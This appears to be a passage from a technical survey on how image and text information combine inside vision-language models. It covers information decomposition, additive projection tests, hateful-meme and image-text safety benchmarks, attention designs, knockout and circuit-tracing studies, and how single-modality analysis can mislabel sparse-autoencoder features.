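The two definitions give the same result for every row of the table above, but not for the activations (0, 4, 0, 8), where the image and text together provide 1.5 bits of information. Williams and Beer's measure divides these into 0.5 redundant, 0.5 unique to the image and 0.5 synergistic. Bertschinger's divides them into 1 unique to the image and 0.5 unique to the text, with no redundancy or synergy. The difference comes from the outcomes 4 and 8, for which the image rules out 0 and the text rules out the other nonzero value. Each source reduces the surprise by one bit, and Williams and Beer's measure counts these equal amounts as the same information, although the sources rule out different things. Bertschinger's result seems more natural for this feature, since the image determines whether it fires and the text determines how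 strongly.

There are many other definitions, and *From Babel to Boole* (2023), a paper on how such decompositions are organised, cites about a dozen papers with their own measures or approaches. In *Reconsidering unique information*, Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved that the Bertschinger measures can't be extended to more than two sources as a non-negative decomposition of the kind Williams and Beer proposed. This would be a problem for anyone treating the image, the user's question and the system's instructions as three separate inputs.

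PID values also depend on which inputs occur together. If pictures of kayaks always came with questions about danger, and other pictures never did, the AND feature would fire half the time and either input alone would predict it perfectly. All the information would then be redundant, although the feature would be unchanged.

### The additive projection test

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, applied the idea of interaction to a whole model's predictions. They were concerned that a model might appear to combine image and text when it only adds a score for each. They call a model additive if its output can be written as f(t, v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v), where t is the text and v the image. Their test finds the additive function closest to a trained model and measures how much accuracy drops when that function replaces the model.

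The test runs the model on every text in the evaluation set paired with every image. For 500 examples, that means 250,000 runs. It then averages the outputs for each text over all images and for each image over all texts. The additive prediction for a pair is its text average plus its image average, minus the average of all the outputs. Hessel and Lee prove that this gives the smallest squared error of any additive function on those pairs.

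For the pattern that requires both inputs, (0, 0, 0, 6), the overall average is 1.5. The average is 3 when the content is present in the image and 0 when it is absent, and the same holds for the text. The additive predictions are therefore −1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. Each differs from the true value by 1.5, a quarter of the interaction. If the model only has to answer yes or no, applying a cut-off of 3 to these predictions still gives the right answer in all four cases. For the mismatch detector, every additive prediction is 3, so no cut-off can separate the cases.

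In a classification task, the test therefore detects only interactions that change the chosen answer. Hessel and Lee point out that a sum can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one binary image feature and one binary text feature. The two exceptions are XOR (the mismatch detector) and its opposite (the match detector). Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random functions of three binary image features and three binary text features, and found none that a sum could fit perfectly.

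They first checked the test on tasks that require interaction. In a synthetic task, the model had to decide whether the dot product of two vectors was positive, with one vector hidden in the "image" and the other in the "text". A neural network got 99.0 per cent right, and its additive version got 53.8 per cent, close to chance. They also tested LXMERT, a transformer for image-text tasks, on two question-answering datasets designed to require both inputs. Its additive version scored 40.5 per cent on VQA 2.0, down from 70.3, and 41.0 per cent on GQA, down from 60.3. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4 and 18.1 per cent, so the additive version still used some information from the separate inputs.

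Seven tasks built from social media posts produced a very different result. They included identifying the intent behind an Instagram post, judging the sentiment of a tweet and predicting which of two Reddit posts would be more popular. On six of the seven, the additive version performed about as well as the original. On the other, which was about how a tweet's text and picture relate, it scored 2.4 points lower. For one of the sentiment tasks, a simple additive model scored 76.1 per cent and the best model that allowed interaction scored 80.9 per cent. The additive version of that better model still scored 80.7 per cent, so interaction explained little of the gain.

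These models are from 2020, and current VLMs are far more capable, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful because it separates what a model could compute from what it does compute on a particular dataset. Hessel and Lee caution that a good additive score does not show that the task needs no interaction between image and text, because their models may have been too weak, or had too little data, to learn one.

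### Memes that become harmless when one part changes

Many datasets let a model score well using only the image or only the text, so researchers have built others on which such a model scores poorly. Facebook AI released an influential one in 2020, with more than 10,000 memes. For each hateful meme, the dataset's creators looked for a "benign confounder", a minimal replacement of the image or the text that makes the meme harmless (*The Hateful Memes Challenge*, 2020).

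The phrase "love the way you smell today" becomes an insult when it appears over a picture of a skunk. The insult disappears if the picture shows a bunch of roses instead, or if the phrase over the skunk is "we saw this in the garden". In an example from *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), the word "blast" beside a man in traditional clothing suggests an explosion and makes the meme a racist stereotype, but the word is harmless beside friends dancing at a concert.

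In the two-by-two table, the original meme is f11, the same image with new text is f10, and the same text with a new image is f01. The expected answers are "hateful" for f11 and "not hateful" for the other two, the pattern that requires both inputs. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the evaluation sets were designed to contain 40 per cent memes that are hateful only when image and text are combined, 10 per cent that are hateful because of one input, 20 per cent with a harmless replacement text, 20 per cent with a harmless replacement image, and 10 per cent random harmless memes. In almost all of the memes that were hateful because of one input, that input was the text.

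*Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (2020) reports that leading models at the time reached an accuracy of 64.73 per cent and did much worse than people. A model that used only the image would give the same answer for the skunk with either text, so replacing the text rules out that shortcut.

These replacements are less effective against models that add separate scores for image and text. A model could give the skunk one point and the phrase about smell one point, and label a meme hateful at two points. It would get the skunk meme and both replacements right. Catching it would require mixing parts of different memes. If "everyone came to your party" is cruel over a picture of an empty room, that phrase would also earn a point, and the model would then label it hateful over a picture of a skunk, where it makes little sense. Hessel and Lee are more optimistic,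 writing that carefully chosen additional examples can often defeat additive models too. The additive projection test would still settle how a particular model got its answers, because it pairs every text with every image.

### Judging whether an image and a question are safe together

The same problem arises when a VLM has to decide whether to help a user. Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, give the example of a photograph of a rooftop with the text "I've always wondered what falling feels like". Each is harmless alone, but together they suggest the user may be thinking of suicide.

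VLSU, developed at Apple, contains 8,187 image-text pairs in 15 categories of harm. Each pair has three labels (safe, borderline or unsafe), for the image alone, the text alone and the two together. Borderline material refers to something harmful without encouraging it, as in a question about the history of a genocide. The rooftop example has the pattern safe-safe-unsafe. Of the 27 possible patterns, 17 occur in the dataset. Some of the others make no sense, since a picture can't make a clearly unsafe text safe.

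The researchers made the pairs by having a language model suggest subjects for pictures, retrieving real photographs of them, and having a model write a text for each photograph to fit a particular safety pattern. Annotators, usually three per pair, then graded the text and the combination, while one of the paper's authors graded the images. Individual annotators reached an F1 score of 91 per cent against the majority label. F1 combines the share of true cases that a judge finds with the share of the judge's positive answers that are correct. The best of the 17 models scored 74.6 per cent at separating unsafe pairs from all others. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

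Palaskar and colleagues plotted five models' accuracy at choosing among the three labels. Accuracy was about 90 per cent when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but 20 to 55 per cent when only the combination was unsafe. The models also often labelled a combination unsafe when it was safe or borderline but one input was unsafe, as with an educational question about a violent photograph.

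A model that calls a pair unsafe whenever either part is unsafe would make both mistakes. That rule is an OR, the pattern of a shared concept, and it works for most of the dataset. It misses the rooftop example, where neither part is unsafe alone, and wrongly flags the educational question, where one part is unsafe but the pair is safe. A shared feature for harmful content could support this rule, but recognising an unsafe pair made of two safe parts requires something that responds to the combination.

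The 20 to 55 per cent range is based on few examples. The paper's table of agreement between annotators lists only 126 pairs of grades for the safe-safe-unsafe pattern, which suggests a few dozen items. With 40 items, a score of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. That is too small to explain the gap to 90 per cent, but differences between individual models within the range may be due to chance.

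Palaskar and colleagues also tested models on the image alone and the text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 67.4 per cent for images, 72.3 for texts and 65.3 for combinations. In 34 per cent of its errors on combinations, the model had classified both parts correctly, and they conclude that it failed to combine them. That is plausible for the rooftop example. In other cases, the model may have combined them correctly but used a different threshold between borderline and unsafe. People also disagreed about this threshold. When the image and the text were both borderline and the combination unsafe, pairs of annotators agreed only 54 per cent of the time.

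The instructions also affected how often the models refused. When the instruction emphasised harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused to answer 90.8 per cent of unsafe pairs and 62.4 per cent of borderline ones. When it emphasised helpfulness, the model refused 53.9 per cent of unsafe pairs and 10.4 per cent of borderline ones. Palaskar and colleagues take this to mean that the instruction changed how readily the model refuses without making it better at telling unsafe pairs from borderline ones.

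Other benchmarks test for shortcuts more directly. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each item that requires both image and text with a text-only version. If a model behaves the same way on both versions, it may have relied on the words alone.

### Information decompositions of large VLMs

PID can provide a broader measure that doesn't depend on a particular kind of mistake. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, applied it to 26 generative VLMs from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. They adapted a 2023 method by Paul Pu Liang and colleagues for estimating the four quantities in multimodal data. The method trains small neural networks to estimate the relationship between the sources that Bertschinger's definition requires, because calculating it exactly would be impractical for embeddings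 with thousands of dimensions.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, and the outcome Y was the probability they gave to each option. Xiu and colleagues ran each model three times: with both inputs, with the text replaced by noise, and with the image replaced by noise. They matched the noise to the average and spread of the real embeddings to keep the model's inputs close to their usual range. The calculation did not use the correct answers, so the results describe how a model reached its predictions, right or wrong.

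Most of the information was either synergistic or unique to the text, and little was redundant or unique to the image throughout. Synergy was higher on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture. Synergy was lower, and the models relied more on the text, on Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, and PMC-VQA, which asks about medical images. Synergy also varied between models. On MMBench, it was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and 0.17 for Gemma 3 with 4 billion.

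Models with more synergy tended to be more accurate on MMBench and POPE, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was weaker on PMC-VQA, at 0.43, and on Reefknot, at 0.36, where it could be due to chance. Part of the correlation may reflect how well the models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues marked an answer wrong unless it began with the letter of the correct option, and treated a model as having no preference if it gave little probability to any option. A model that wrote full sentences could therefore score low on both synergy and accuracy.

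As a check, they removed the image and measured how much accuracy fell. The drop correlated with synergy at 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE. This confirms that the models with high synergy used the image, but it doesn't separate synergy from the image's unique contribution. The formulas in *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) show that the information an image adds once the text is known equals the unique visual part plus the synergistic part, so removing the image takes away both.

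Much of the synergy may also follow from the multiple-choice format. The question and its options are in the text, so a model given only a picture of a map has no basis for choosing between A and B, even if it recognises the state. In a worked example from Xiu and colleagues, all four models assigned each option a probability of 25 per cent when given only the image. Almost any use of the picture would then count as synergy, including reading off a colour that the question asks about. High synergy shows that the answer depended on both inputs, but not that the model did anything as demanding as understanding the rooftop example.

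This objection applies less to the comparison across training stages, because the format stayed the same. Xiu and colleagues repeated LLaVA-1.5's training and measured the model at four points in each of the two stages. Synergy stayed low in the first stage, which leaves the language model unchanged, and rose in the second, which updates it. The 7-billion-parameter version gained more synergy, and the 13-billion-parameter version gained more information unique to the text.

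Within a model family, larger models often, but not always, had more synergy on MMBench and POPE. From the 2- to the 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, synergy rose by 36.8 per cent and accuracy by 7.3 points. From the 3- to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, synergy fell by 6.3 per cent, but accuracy still rose slightly. Xiu and colleagues describe all of these relationships as associations and don't claim that synergy causes accuracy.

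### From a model's behaviour to its features

None of these results shows that a model has a single feature for the combination. Suppose a VLM refuses to answer when a refusal score exceeds 4. A visual feature for high places adds 3 to the score, and a textual feature for falling adds 3. The model refuses only when both features are active, so refusal depends on both the image and the text. But each feature depends on only one of them, and the combination has an effect only at the threshold.

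A model can detect mismatches without a mismatch feature, although it needs more than a sum with a threshold. One feature could fire for red in the image but not the text, with activations (0, 1, 0, 0), and another for red in the text but not the image, with (0, 0, 1, 0). If the model adds them, the output is (0, 1, 1, 0), the pattern of a mismatch detector. A researcher looking for one feature that fires on every mismatch would find nothing, even though the model detects them all.

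CLIP's score can depend strongly on the combination of image and text, even though neither of its networks can contain a joint feature. The score comes from a final dot product, the same kind of operation as in Hessel and Lee's synthetic task, where the additive version fell to near chance.

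## Where image and text can combine inside a model

An activation can depend only on inputs that have reached it, so a model's design limits where each kind of feature can exist. CLIP's image network and text network cannot contain joint features, because neither receives the other's input. Changing the caption does not change the activation of a feature in the image network, so f11 equals f10 and f01 equals f00 in the two-by-two table, and the interaction is zero.

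An SAE trained on both image and text embeddings still processes one embedding at a time, so it can't learn joint features, which depend on an image and a text together. A zebra feature may fire on a photograph and on its caption, but each activation depends on only one of them.

### The similarity score as a sum over feature pairs

To see how image and text combine in a dual encoder's final score, write the image embedding u as a sum of feature directions dᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the text embedding w as a sum of directions dⱼ with strengths cⱼ. The SAE's offset can count as one more feature, with a constant strength of 1. Apart from reconstruction error, the score is

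u · w = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ)

Each term is the product of the strength of one image feature, the strength of one text feature, and the overlap between their directions. The overlap is fixed once training ends, so the image and the text combine only when the two strengths are multiplied.

Suppose a photograph of a red car activates a shared car feature at 0.8 and a shared red feature at 0.6, while the caption "a blue car" activates the car feature at 0.8 and a blue feature at 0.6. Suppose also that the red and blue directions have an overlap of 0.3, and the car direction is at right angles to both. The car feature contributes 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.64 to the score, and the two colours contribute 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.108. If the caption is "a red car" instead, the colour term rises to 0.36.

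| | "a red car" | "a blue car" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a red car | 1.000 | 0.748 |
| Photograph of a blue car | 0.748 | 1.000 |

The interaction is 1 − 0.748 − 0.748 + 1 = 0.504, although no feature in either network responds to the match. In general, the interaction can be computed without an SAE as (u₁ − u₀) · (w₁ − w₀), where u₀ and u₁ are the embeddings of two pictures and w₀ and w₁ are those of two captions. It is large when changing the picture and changing the caption shift the embeddings in similar directions, and zero when the two shifts are at right angles.

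A shared feature contributes to this sum by pairing with itself, while paired features contribute through the overlap between their two directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues studied six dual encoders with an SAE trained to favour features that fire in both modalities, and concluded that those features carry all the signal that aligns pictures with captions. Removing the features that fire in only one modality closed the modality gap without harming performance. This may be possible because, in the formula, a feature that fires equally strongly on every photograph adds the same amount to a caption's score whatever the photograph shows, so it contributes nothing to the interaction. Papadimitriou and colleagues, using a different SAE, instead gave the main role to bridges between separate image and text features.

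### What one-way attention allows

In a generative VLM, only attention moves information between positions. Most of these models use causal attention, which prevents each position from receiving information from later ones. The model does this by adding minus infinity to the attention scores of all later positions before turning the scores into weights, which makes those positions' weights zero.

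The usual order is image, question, answer. In every layer, each image token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so information from the question never reaches the image tokens, however many layers the model has. If a user replaces "What colour is the car?" with "How many doors does it have?", every activation at every image position stays the same. An SAE applied at those positions therefore can't find a feature that depends on both the image and the question.

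However, image tokens can depend on text that comes before the image, including system instructions, earlier turns of a conversation and anything the user typed before inserting the image.

A text position after the image can depend on the whole image, but only on the words up to that point. At "colour" in "What colour is the car?", the model has the whole image but has not yet reached "car". A feature for the colour of the car could appear at "car" or at any later position, including those where the model writes its answer.

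Attention can produce a real interaction between image and text at these positions. At the word "car", the model compares a vector computed from that position with one from each image patch, and the match determines how much information it brings in from the patch. Suppose the picture shows a red car under a blue sky. If the question is about the car, and the model takes 90 per cent of its visual information from the car and 10 per cent from the sky, the amount of "red" that arrives is 0.9. If the question is about the sky and the percentages are reversed, the amount is 0.1. For a blue car under a red sky, the amounts are 0.1 for the car question and 0.9 for the sky question. The interaction is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.6. CLIP's score also comes from multiplying image by text, but here the result becomes part of an activation, and later layers can build features from it.

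If the question comes before the image, the question tokens can't depend on the image, so features there are purely textual. The image tokens can depend on the question, so a feature at an image patch could mean "this is the object the user asked about". The answer tokens still depend on both. Changing only the order of the inputs can therefore change where joint features are possible.

### Designs with other attention rules

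In PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, image tokens can attend to the prompt even though the image comes first in the sequence. *PaliGemma* (Beyer, Steiner et al., 2024) describes full attention over the image and the prompt, with only the answer restricted to earlier tokens. The prompt can therefore change how the model represents the image, and joint features can exist at both image and prompt positions. PaliGemma's separate image network, SigLIP, receives only pixels, so any feature inside that network is visual.

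Gemma 3 has a more limited exception. Its image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*. Each patch therefore has access to the rest of the picture, but not to a question that comes after the picture. This can improve the image representations. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) measured how accurately the activation at each patch predicts the labels of the pixels it covers. For the first patch in the sequence, accuracy was 62 per cent with causal attention and 76 per cent with two-way attention.

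Two-way attention isn't always better than causal attention. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) compared the two for image tokens, with the image either at the start of the sequence or inside the user's message. Text tokens remained causal in all four versions. In each run, the training loss plateaued before the model began to use the image more precisely. That change came earliest, at step 647, with causal attention and the image inside the message, and latest, at step 1,230, with causal attention and the image at the start.

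A model's published design may not show which attention rule it used, because researchers can change the rule after training. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) reports that giving visual tokens access to later tokens improved performance, even in models trained without that access. Anyone who labels features at image positions needs to know which rule the model used when it processed the examples.

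DeepMind's Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps the image outside the text sequence. It adds cross-attention layers between the layers of an existing language model, and in these layers text tokens attend to visual tokens. A separate module computes 64 visual tokens for each image without using the text, and the language model never updates them, so they can contain only visual features, whether the question comes before or after the image. Each text token attends directly only to the most recent image before it, but information from earlier images can reach it through earlier text.

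| Design | Image positions depend on | Prompt positions depend on | Answer positions depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual encoder | Image | Text | No answer positions |
| Causal attention, image first | Image | Image and text | Image and text |
| Causal attention, question first | Image and text | Text | Image and text |
| PaliGemma | Image and text | Image and text | Image and text |
| Flamingo, image first | Image | Image and text | Image and text |

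The entries show which dependence is possible. A feature at a prompt position may still ignore the picture completely.

### Token type and source

Knowing a feature's token type (whether it fires at an image or a text position) isn't enough to identify its source (the input that caused it to fire).

| | Source: image | Source: text |
|---|---|---|
| **Fires at image positions** | Fires on patches that show stripes, whatever the user asks | Fires on every patch when an earlier instruction asks the model to count, whatever the picture shows |
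| **Fires at text positions** | Fires on the answer word "yes" when the picture contains a zebra, and not on the same word when it doesn't | Fires on "colour" in a question, whatever the picture shows |

With causal attention, the top-right case can't occur for text that follows the image. The bottom-left case is possible in every generative design in the previous table. A researcher who collected only the texts that most activate the zebra feature would find answers containing "yes" and might conclude that the feature is a textual feature for agreement.

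Features that fire on answer words are especially ambiguous because the picture can activate them in two ways. If a feature fires on "red" in the answer to a question about a car, the picture may have activated it through attention, or the picture may have led the model to write "red" and the word alone then activated the feature. In the second case, the feature would also fire if a user typed "red" without a picture. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by keeping the answer word fixed and changing the picture.

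### How image information reaches text positions

Attention rules determine where image and text can combine, but not whether they do. Researchers test this with attention knockout, in which they zero the attention from one chosen set of positions to another and measure how the output changes.

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied InternVL2-76B, a vision-language model with 76 billion parameters. They gave the model 80 photographs, each with the request "describe the image". The request's tokens made up less than 5 per cent of the sequence but received over 60 per cent of the attention from the answer tokens, which is surprising because the request was the same for every photograph.

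They then blocked the answer tokens from attending to the image, so that visual information could reach the answer only through the request. A language model listed the objects in the new and original descriptions, and the researchers computed an F1 score for the overlap. The score was 0.4. Even when blocking attention had almost no effect, the score was only about 0.8, because the language model compared the descriptions imperfectly. For a photograph of a pigeon standing on a bagel, the model still described a pigeon but left out the bagel. The words "describe the image" don't mention a pigeon, so the activations at those positions must have contained information about the picture.

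When Kaduri and colleagues instead blocked the request tokens from attending to the image, F1 fell to zero, even though the answer tokens could still attend to it directly. They conclude that the request tokens hold an essential summary of the image. In their printed examples, however, the model outputs an apology and a statement that it can't describe images. The request tokens may therefore also affect whether the model responds as if an image is present. If so, the zero overstates how much of the description depends on those tokens.

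Another of their tests measured how much detail the summary holds. They kept the activations from "describe the image" and used them to answer yes-or-no questions about the picture. With the request tokens alone, average accuracy was 61 per cent. It was at least 70 per cent for recognising celebrities, artworks and scenes, but close to chance (50 per cent) for counting, colour and position. Adding the 5 per cent of image tokens that received the most attention raised the average to 81 per cent, near the 85 per cent the model reached with full access. The request tokens seem to hold the gist, while details come from the image tokens. Most of that transfer happens in the middle of the network. Allowing attention to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, gave F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.81.

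The question positions matter even more for short answers. In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) studied four LLaVA models on six types of question with answers of a word or phrase, such as "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?" They blocked attention in windows of nine layers and measured the relative fall in the probability of the model's answer. Blocking the last position from attending to the question reduced this probability by up to about 30 per cent, while blocking it from attending to the image made almost no difference in most tasks.

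Image information had reached the question positions earlier. In the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, blocking that route reduced the answer's probability by about 60 per cent on average in layers 0 to 4. A second, smaller drop appeared around layer 10, averaging 21 per cent in four of the six tasks. The first drop came mostly from blocking patches outside the objects named in the question, and the second from blocking patches that show those objects. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model transferring a general impression of the scene first, then details relevant to the question. The second stage is the better candidate for joint features, because the information transferred there depends on the question.

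Kaduri and colleagues found that the answer needs direct access to the image, while Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly doesn't. The length and detail of the answers may explain the difference. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) compared short and long answers on the same counting tasks, using Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Blocking the answer positions from the image caused no observed loss of accuracy when the model gave only a number, but it reduced accuracy when the model reasoned step by step first. On synthetic pictures, this loss was about a third smaller if the block began after 32 tokens, and small if it began after 64.

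The model's dependence on the image also varied with what it had already written. It no longer needed direct access to the image once its text listed the colours needed for the count, but it still did if the text correctly answered an earlier question without listing them. Replacing the stored image activations with those of another picture shifted the count towards that picture's count, but had less effect once the model had written down the information it needed. A feature's direct source may therefore be the picture early in an answer and the model's own description of the picture later.

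Osaka and colleagues found that two runs with identical generated text could differ in how much they still depended on the image, based on whether the question positions had been able to attend to it. Those positions apparently held visual information that was missing from the generated text. Osaka and colleagues also caution that a knockout with no effect doesn't prove the information was absent or unused, since another route may compensate.

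### How representations change with depth

Image information can reach a text position without taking the same form as information from text. *Line of Sight* examined this in LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that places the image before the question. The researchers averaged the activations over all image positions and trained a linear probe, a classifier that uses only weighted sums of its inputs, to identify which of 1,000 ImageNet classes the picture belonged to. The probe performed about as well as classifiers trained on the outputs of dedicated image networks, which shows that the class can be read linearly from the language model's activations.

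A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations. They subtracted the average activation for one class from the average for another and added the difference at every image position. When they shifted the activations for a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. This worked best in earlier layers. Differences computed from the written class names instead of images worked no better than random vectors, which suggests that the model represents a pizza in a picture differently from the word "pizza", at least in the layers where image positions still affect the answer.

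Setting all the image activations to zero in early layers badly damaged the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 had a negligible effect. The researchers conclude that the image information has moved to text positions by then, which broadly agrees with Zhang and colleagues. However, the experiment measured whether the descriptions were coherent, not whether they were accurate, so some details may still have been missing.

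Raters called more features multimodal in later layers, but this trend is based on at most 25 SAE features per layer. It is also strongest in layers where zeroing the image positions had little effect on the output. A shared feature that fires on image tokens in these layers may reliably indicate what the picture contains but have little influence on the answer.

### Tracing circuits from image to answer

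Knockout identifies which positions and layers matter, but not which features. Two studies from 2026 looked for the features by tracing circuits, or chains of features that lead from input to output, in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which has 34 layers. Both used transcoders, which have the same sparse structure as SAEs but are trained to predict the output of a layer's feed-forward step from its input. A transcoder's features therefore describe what the step computes as well as what the activation contains.

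Yang and colleagues connected these features in an attribution graph. For one picture and prompt, they held the attention weights and other nonlinear parts of the model fixed, which makes each feature's effect on later ones linear. A connection's strength is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its effect per unit on the later feature. The strengths of the connections into a feature add up to its value before ReLU.

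They report that features encoding both visual and semantic concepts appear only from around layer 20, while features in earlier layers mostly belong to one modality. This is consistent with the evidence that image information reaches text positions much earlier, because it could arrive as visual features and only later activate features that text also activates. In one test, they gave the model a picture of Mars with the text "This is the planet", suppressed the features for Mars and activated features they had found using a picture of Earth. The model's output changed to Earth, so these features affect the answer.

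The graphs are less suited to identifying joint concepts. Incoming connections from both the image and the text don't establish that a feature is joint, because an additive feature would have them too. Fixing the attention weights also hides part of how image and text combine. If the word "car" directed attention to a red patch, the graph would show "red" arriving from the image, but not that the question had selected the patch. Tracing the same picture with several questions would help, but the method is slow. Computing what activates the roughly 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on a high-end processor, and people then grouped the features by hand. Yang and colleagues note that this makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

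*Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues, 2026) traced individual caption words back to image patches. Removing the patches that its method ranked highest made the word less likely, and in the paper's examples the effect was larger than for patches chosen with an SAE. The paper also paired photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top-ranked patches then had almost no effect on the answer, but this alone doesn't validate the ranking, because removing any patches from an irrelevant picture should have little effect. The graphs are better evidence because they had very few connections from the image to the answer. The answer came from the text, although the model's activity at the answer's position could have depended on the picture.

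## How analysis of one modality mislabels features

Suppose a researcher runs thousands of photographs through a VLM, finds a feature that fires on kayaks and on nothing else, and records it as a visual feature for kayaks. That label makes two claims. One is about content, that the feature responds to kayaks, and the photographs support it. The other is about kind, that text makes no difference, and the photographs are no evidence for that. The general argument runs as follows:

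1. A single-modality analysis names a feature from inputs of one kind, either images or texts.
2. It accepts the name if the name fits those inputs.
3. A good fit to those inputs leaves open how the feature responds to the other modality.
4. The label can therefore be wrong even though every observation behind it is right.

The two-by-two table shows why a good fit to one modality usually doesn't establish how a feature depends on the other. If the text never mentions danger, the researcher measures only f00 and f10, and readings of 0 and 6 fit the visual pattern (0, 6, 0, 6), the shared pattern (0, 6, 6, 6) and the mismatch detector (0, 6, 6, 0). If the text always mentions danger, the researcher measures only f01 and f11, and the same readings fit the visual pattern, the feature that requires both inputs (0, 0, 0, 6) and the match detector (6, 0, 0, 6).

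Researchers can test a feature on images alone and still correctly call it visual if the model's design prevents text from affecting it. For example, text never reaches CLIP's image network, so a neuron there is visual even if no one tests it with text. The design of a generative VLM determines much less about which modalities a feature depends on.

The argument also doesn't show how often such labels are wrong, which depends on how many features of each kind a model contains and how the researcher collected the examples.

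### A method that names features from pictures

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of naming for LLaVA-NeXT-8B in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, using the SAE that Lanza and colleagues later adopted. For each feature, they kept the five images, out of 46,684, with the highest average activation over the 576 patches. They then blacked out the inactive patches and had an explainer model, LLaVA-OV-72B, name what remained visible.

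Ranking images by a feature's average activation over all patches favours images in which the feature fires over a large area. An activation of 3 on half the patches gives an average of 1.5, while an activation of 60 on a single patch gives about 0.1. If a feature fires strongly on a small detail, its top images may therefore represent it poorly.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the names of 5,000 features. They shortened each description to a phrase such as "train tracks", had a segmentation model outline what the phrase described, and compared the outline with the patches where the feature had fired. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The average was 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Two regions of equal size that overlap by a third have an IoU of 0.20, so what the names described was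 in roughly the same part of the picture as the patches where the features fired.

CLIP scores averaged 23.6 for the names and 18.2 for the random baseline. Names for materials had the highest IoU, at 0.39. Names for colours scored worst, with an IoU of 0.10 and a CLIP score of 20.3, barely above the 19.6 for random images. GPT-4o judged 89 per cent of 600 names consistent with the highlighted regions. Human experts checked 60 names and agreed in 75 per cent of their judgements, with a margin of error of about ten points.

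These results are respectable for names of image regions, but every measurement compares a name with a picture, and the averages leave out the text positions. A train-track feature that responds to both images and text would score just as well as one that responds only to images. A higher score wouldn't show that a feature is purely visual either. In a smaller comparison of three layers, Zhang and colleagues found that IoU rose from 0.30 in layer 8 to 0.40 in layer 32. *Line of Sight* reports that raters called more features multimodal in the later layers of a related model, so a feature's fit to pictures and its response to text may well increase together.

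Zhang and colleagues studied how features affect text by steering the model, which means holding a feature at a chosen value while the model writes. One feature fired on pictures of eating and on the word "hungry" inside a picture. When they held it at 50 and asked for a story about Alice and Bob, the story turned to greed. Someone who had only the pictures would probably not have predicted this. The experiment shows how the feature affects the model's output, but not whether typing "hungry" would activate it.

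An incomplete name can still be useful, and another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this. LLaVA had wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia, which did not appear on the map in the picture. They estimated how much each feature, at each position, pushed the model towards "yes" over "no". The most influential image patches were the relevant ones, such as the legend and country names, and the most influential word in the question was "Bolivia". They guessed that features for reading text in pictures would redirect the model to the map, and used the picture-based names to find two, for "Barcelona" on street signs and "Los" on traffic signs. Holding either feature at a high value removed the wrong "yes", although with "Los" the model also added information about Bolivia that did not come from the picture.

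A name based only on pictures can be good enough for choosing features for an experiment, and is certainly good enough for finding more photographs of kayaks. But it is a poor guide for suppressing a feature. If the model uses the "kayak" feature for both images and text, suppressing it could also damage the model's answers to text-only questions about kayaks.

### When the text is absent or never changes

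The simplest way to mislabel a feature is to examine only one modality. Suppose a feature fires on kayaks in photographs and on "paddling" in sentences. Even without misreading the data, a researcher with only photographs would call it a visual feature for kayaks, and one with only sentences would call it a textual feature for paddling.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a related objection to SAEs trained only on vision. It describes labelling their features as "difficult and ambiguous", and points out that they do not show how the language model interprets visual features. Its alternative, VISTA, aligns visual tokens with an SAE trained on the language model's text activations. It names each visual token by the text features that fire on it, and uses a "matching rate" to measure how well those names fit what is visible in the image.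 This checks a text-based name against images, which a single-modality analysis never does. It does not test combinations of image and text, however, and a feature that matches in both modalities can still change its response when the user asks a different question.

An analysis that includes text can still miss a feature's dependence on it if the text is the same in every run, however many photographs are used. Suppose a feature at the answer positions fires only when the picture shows a kayaker and the user asks about danger. If the prompt is always "describe the image", the feature never fires, and the explainer reports no concept. If the prompt is always "is this dangerous?", the feature fires for every kayaker and appears to depend only on the image.

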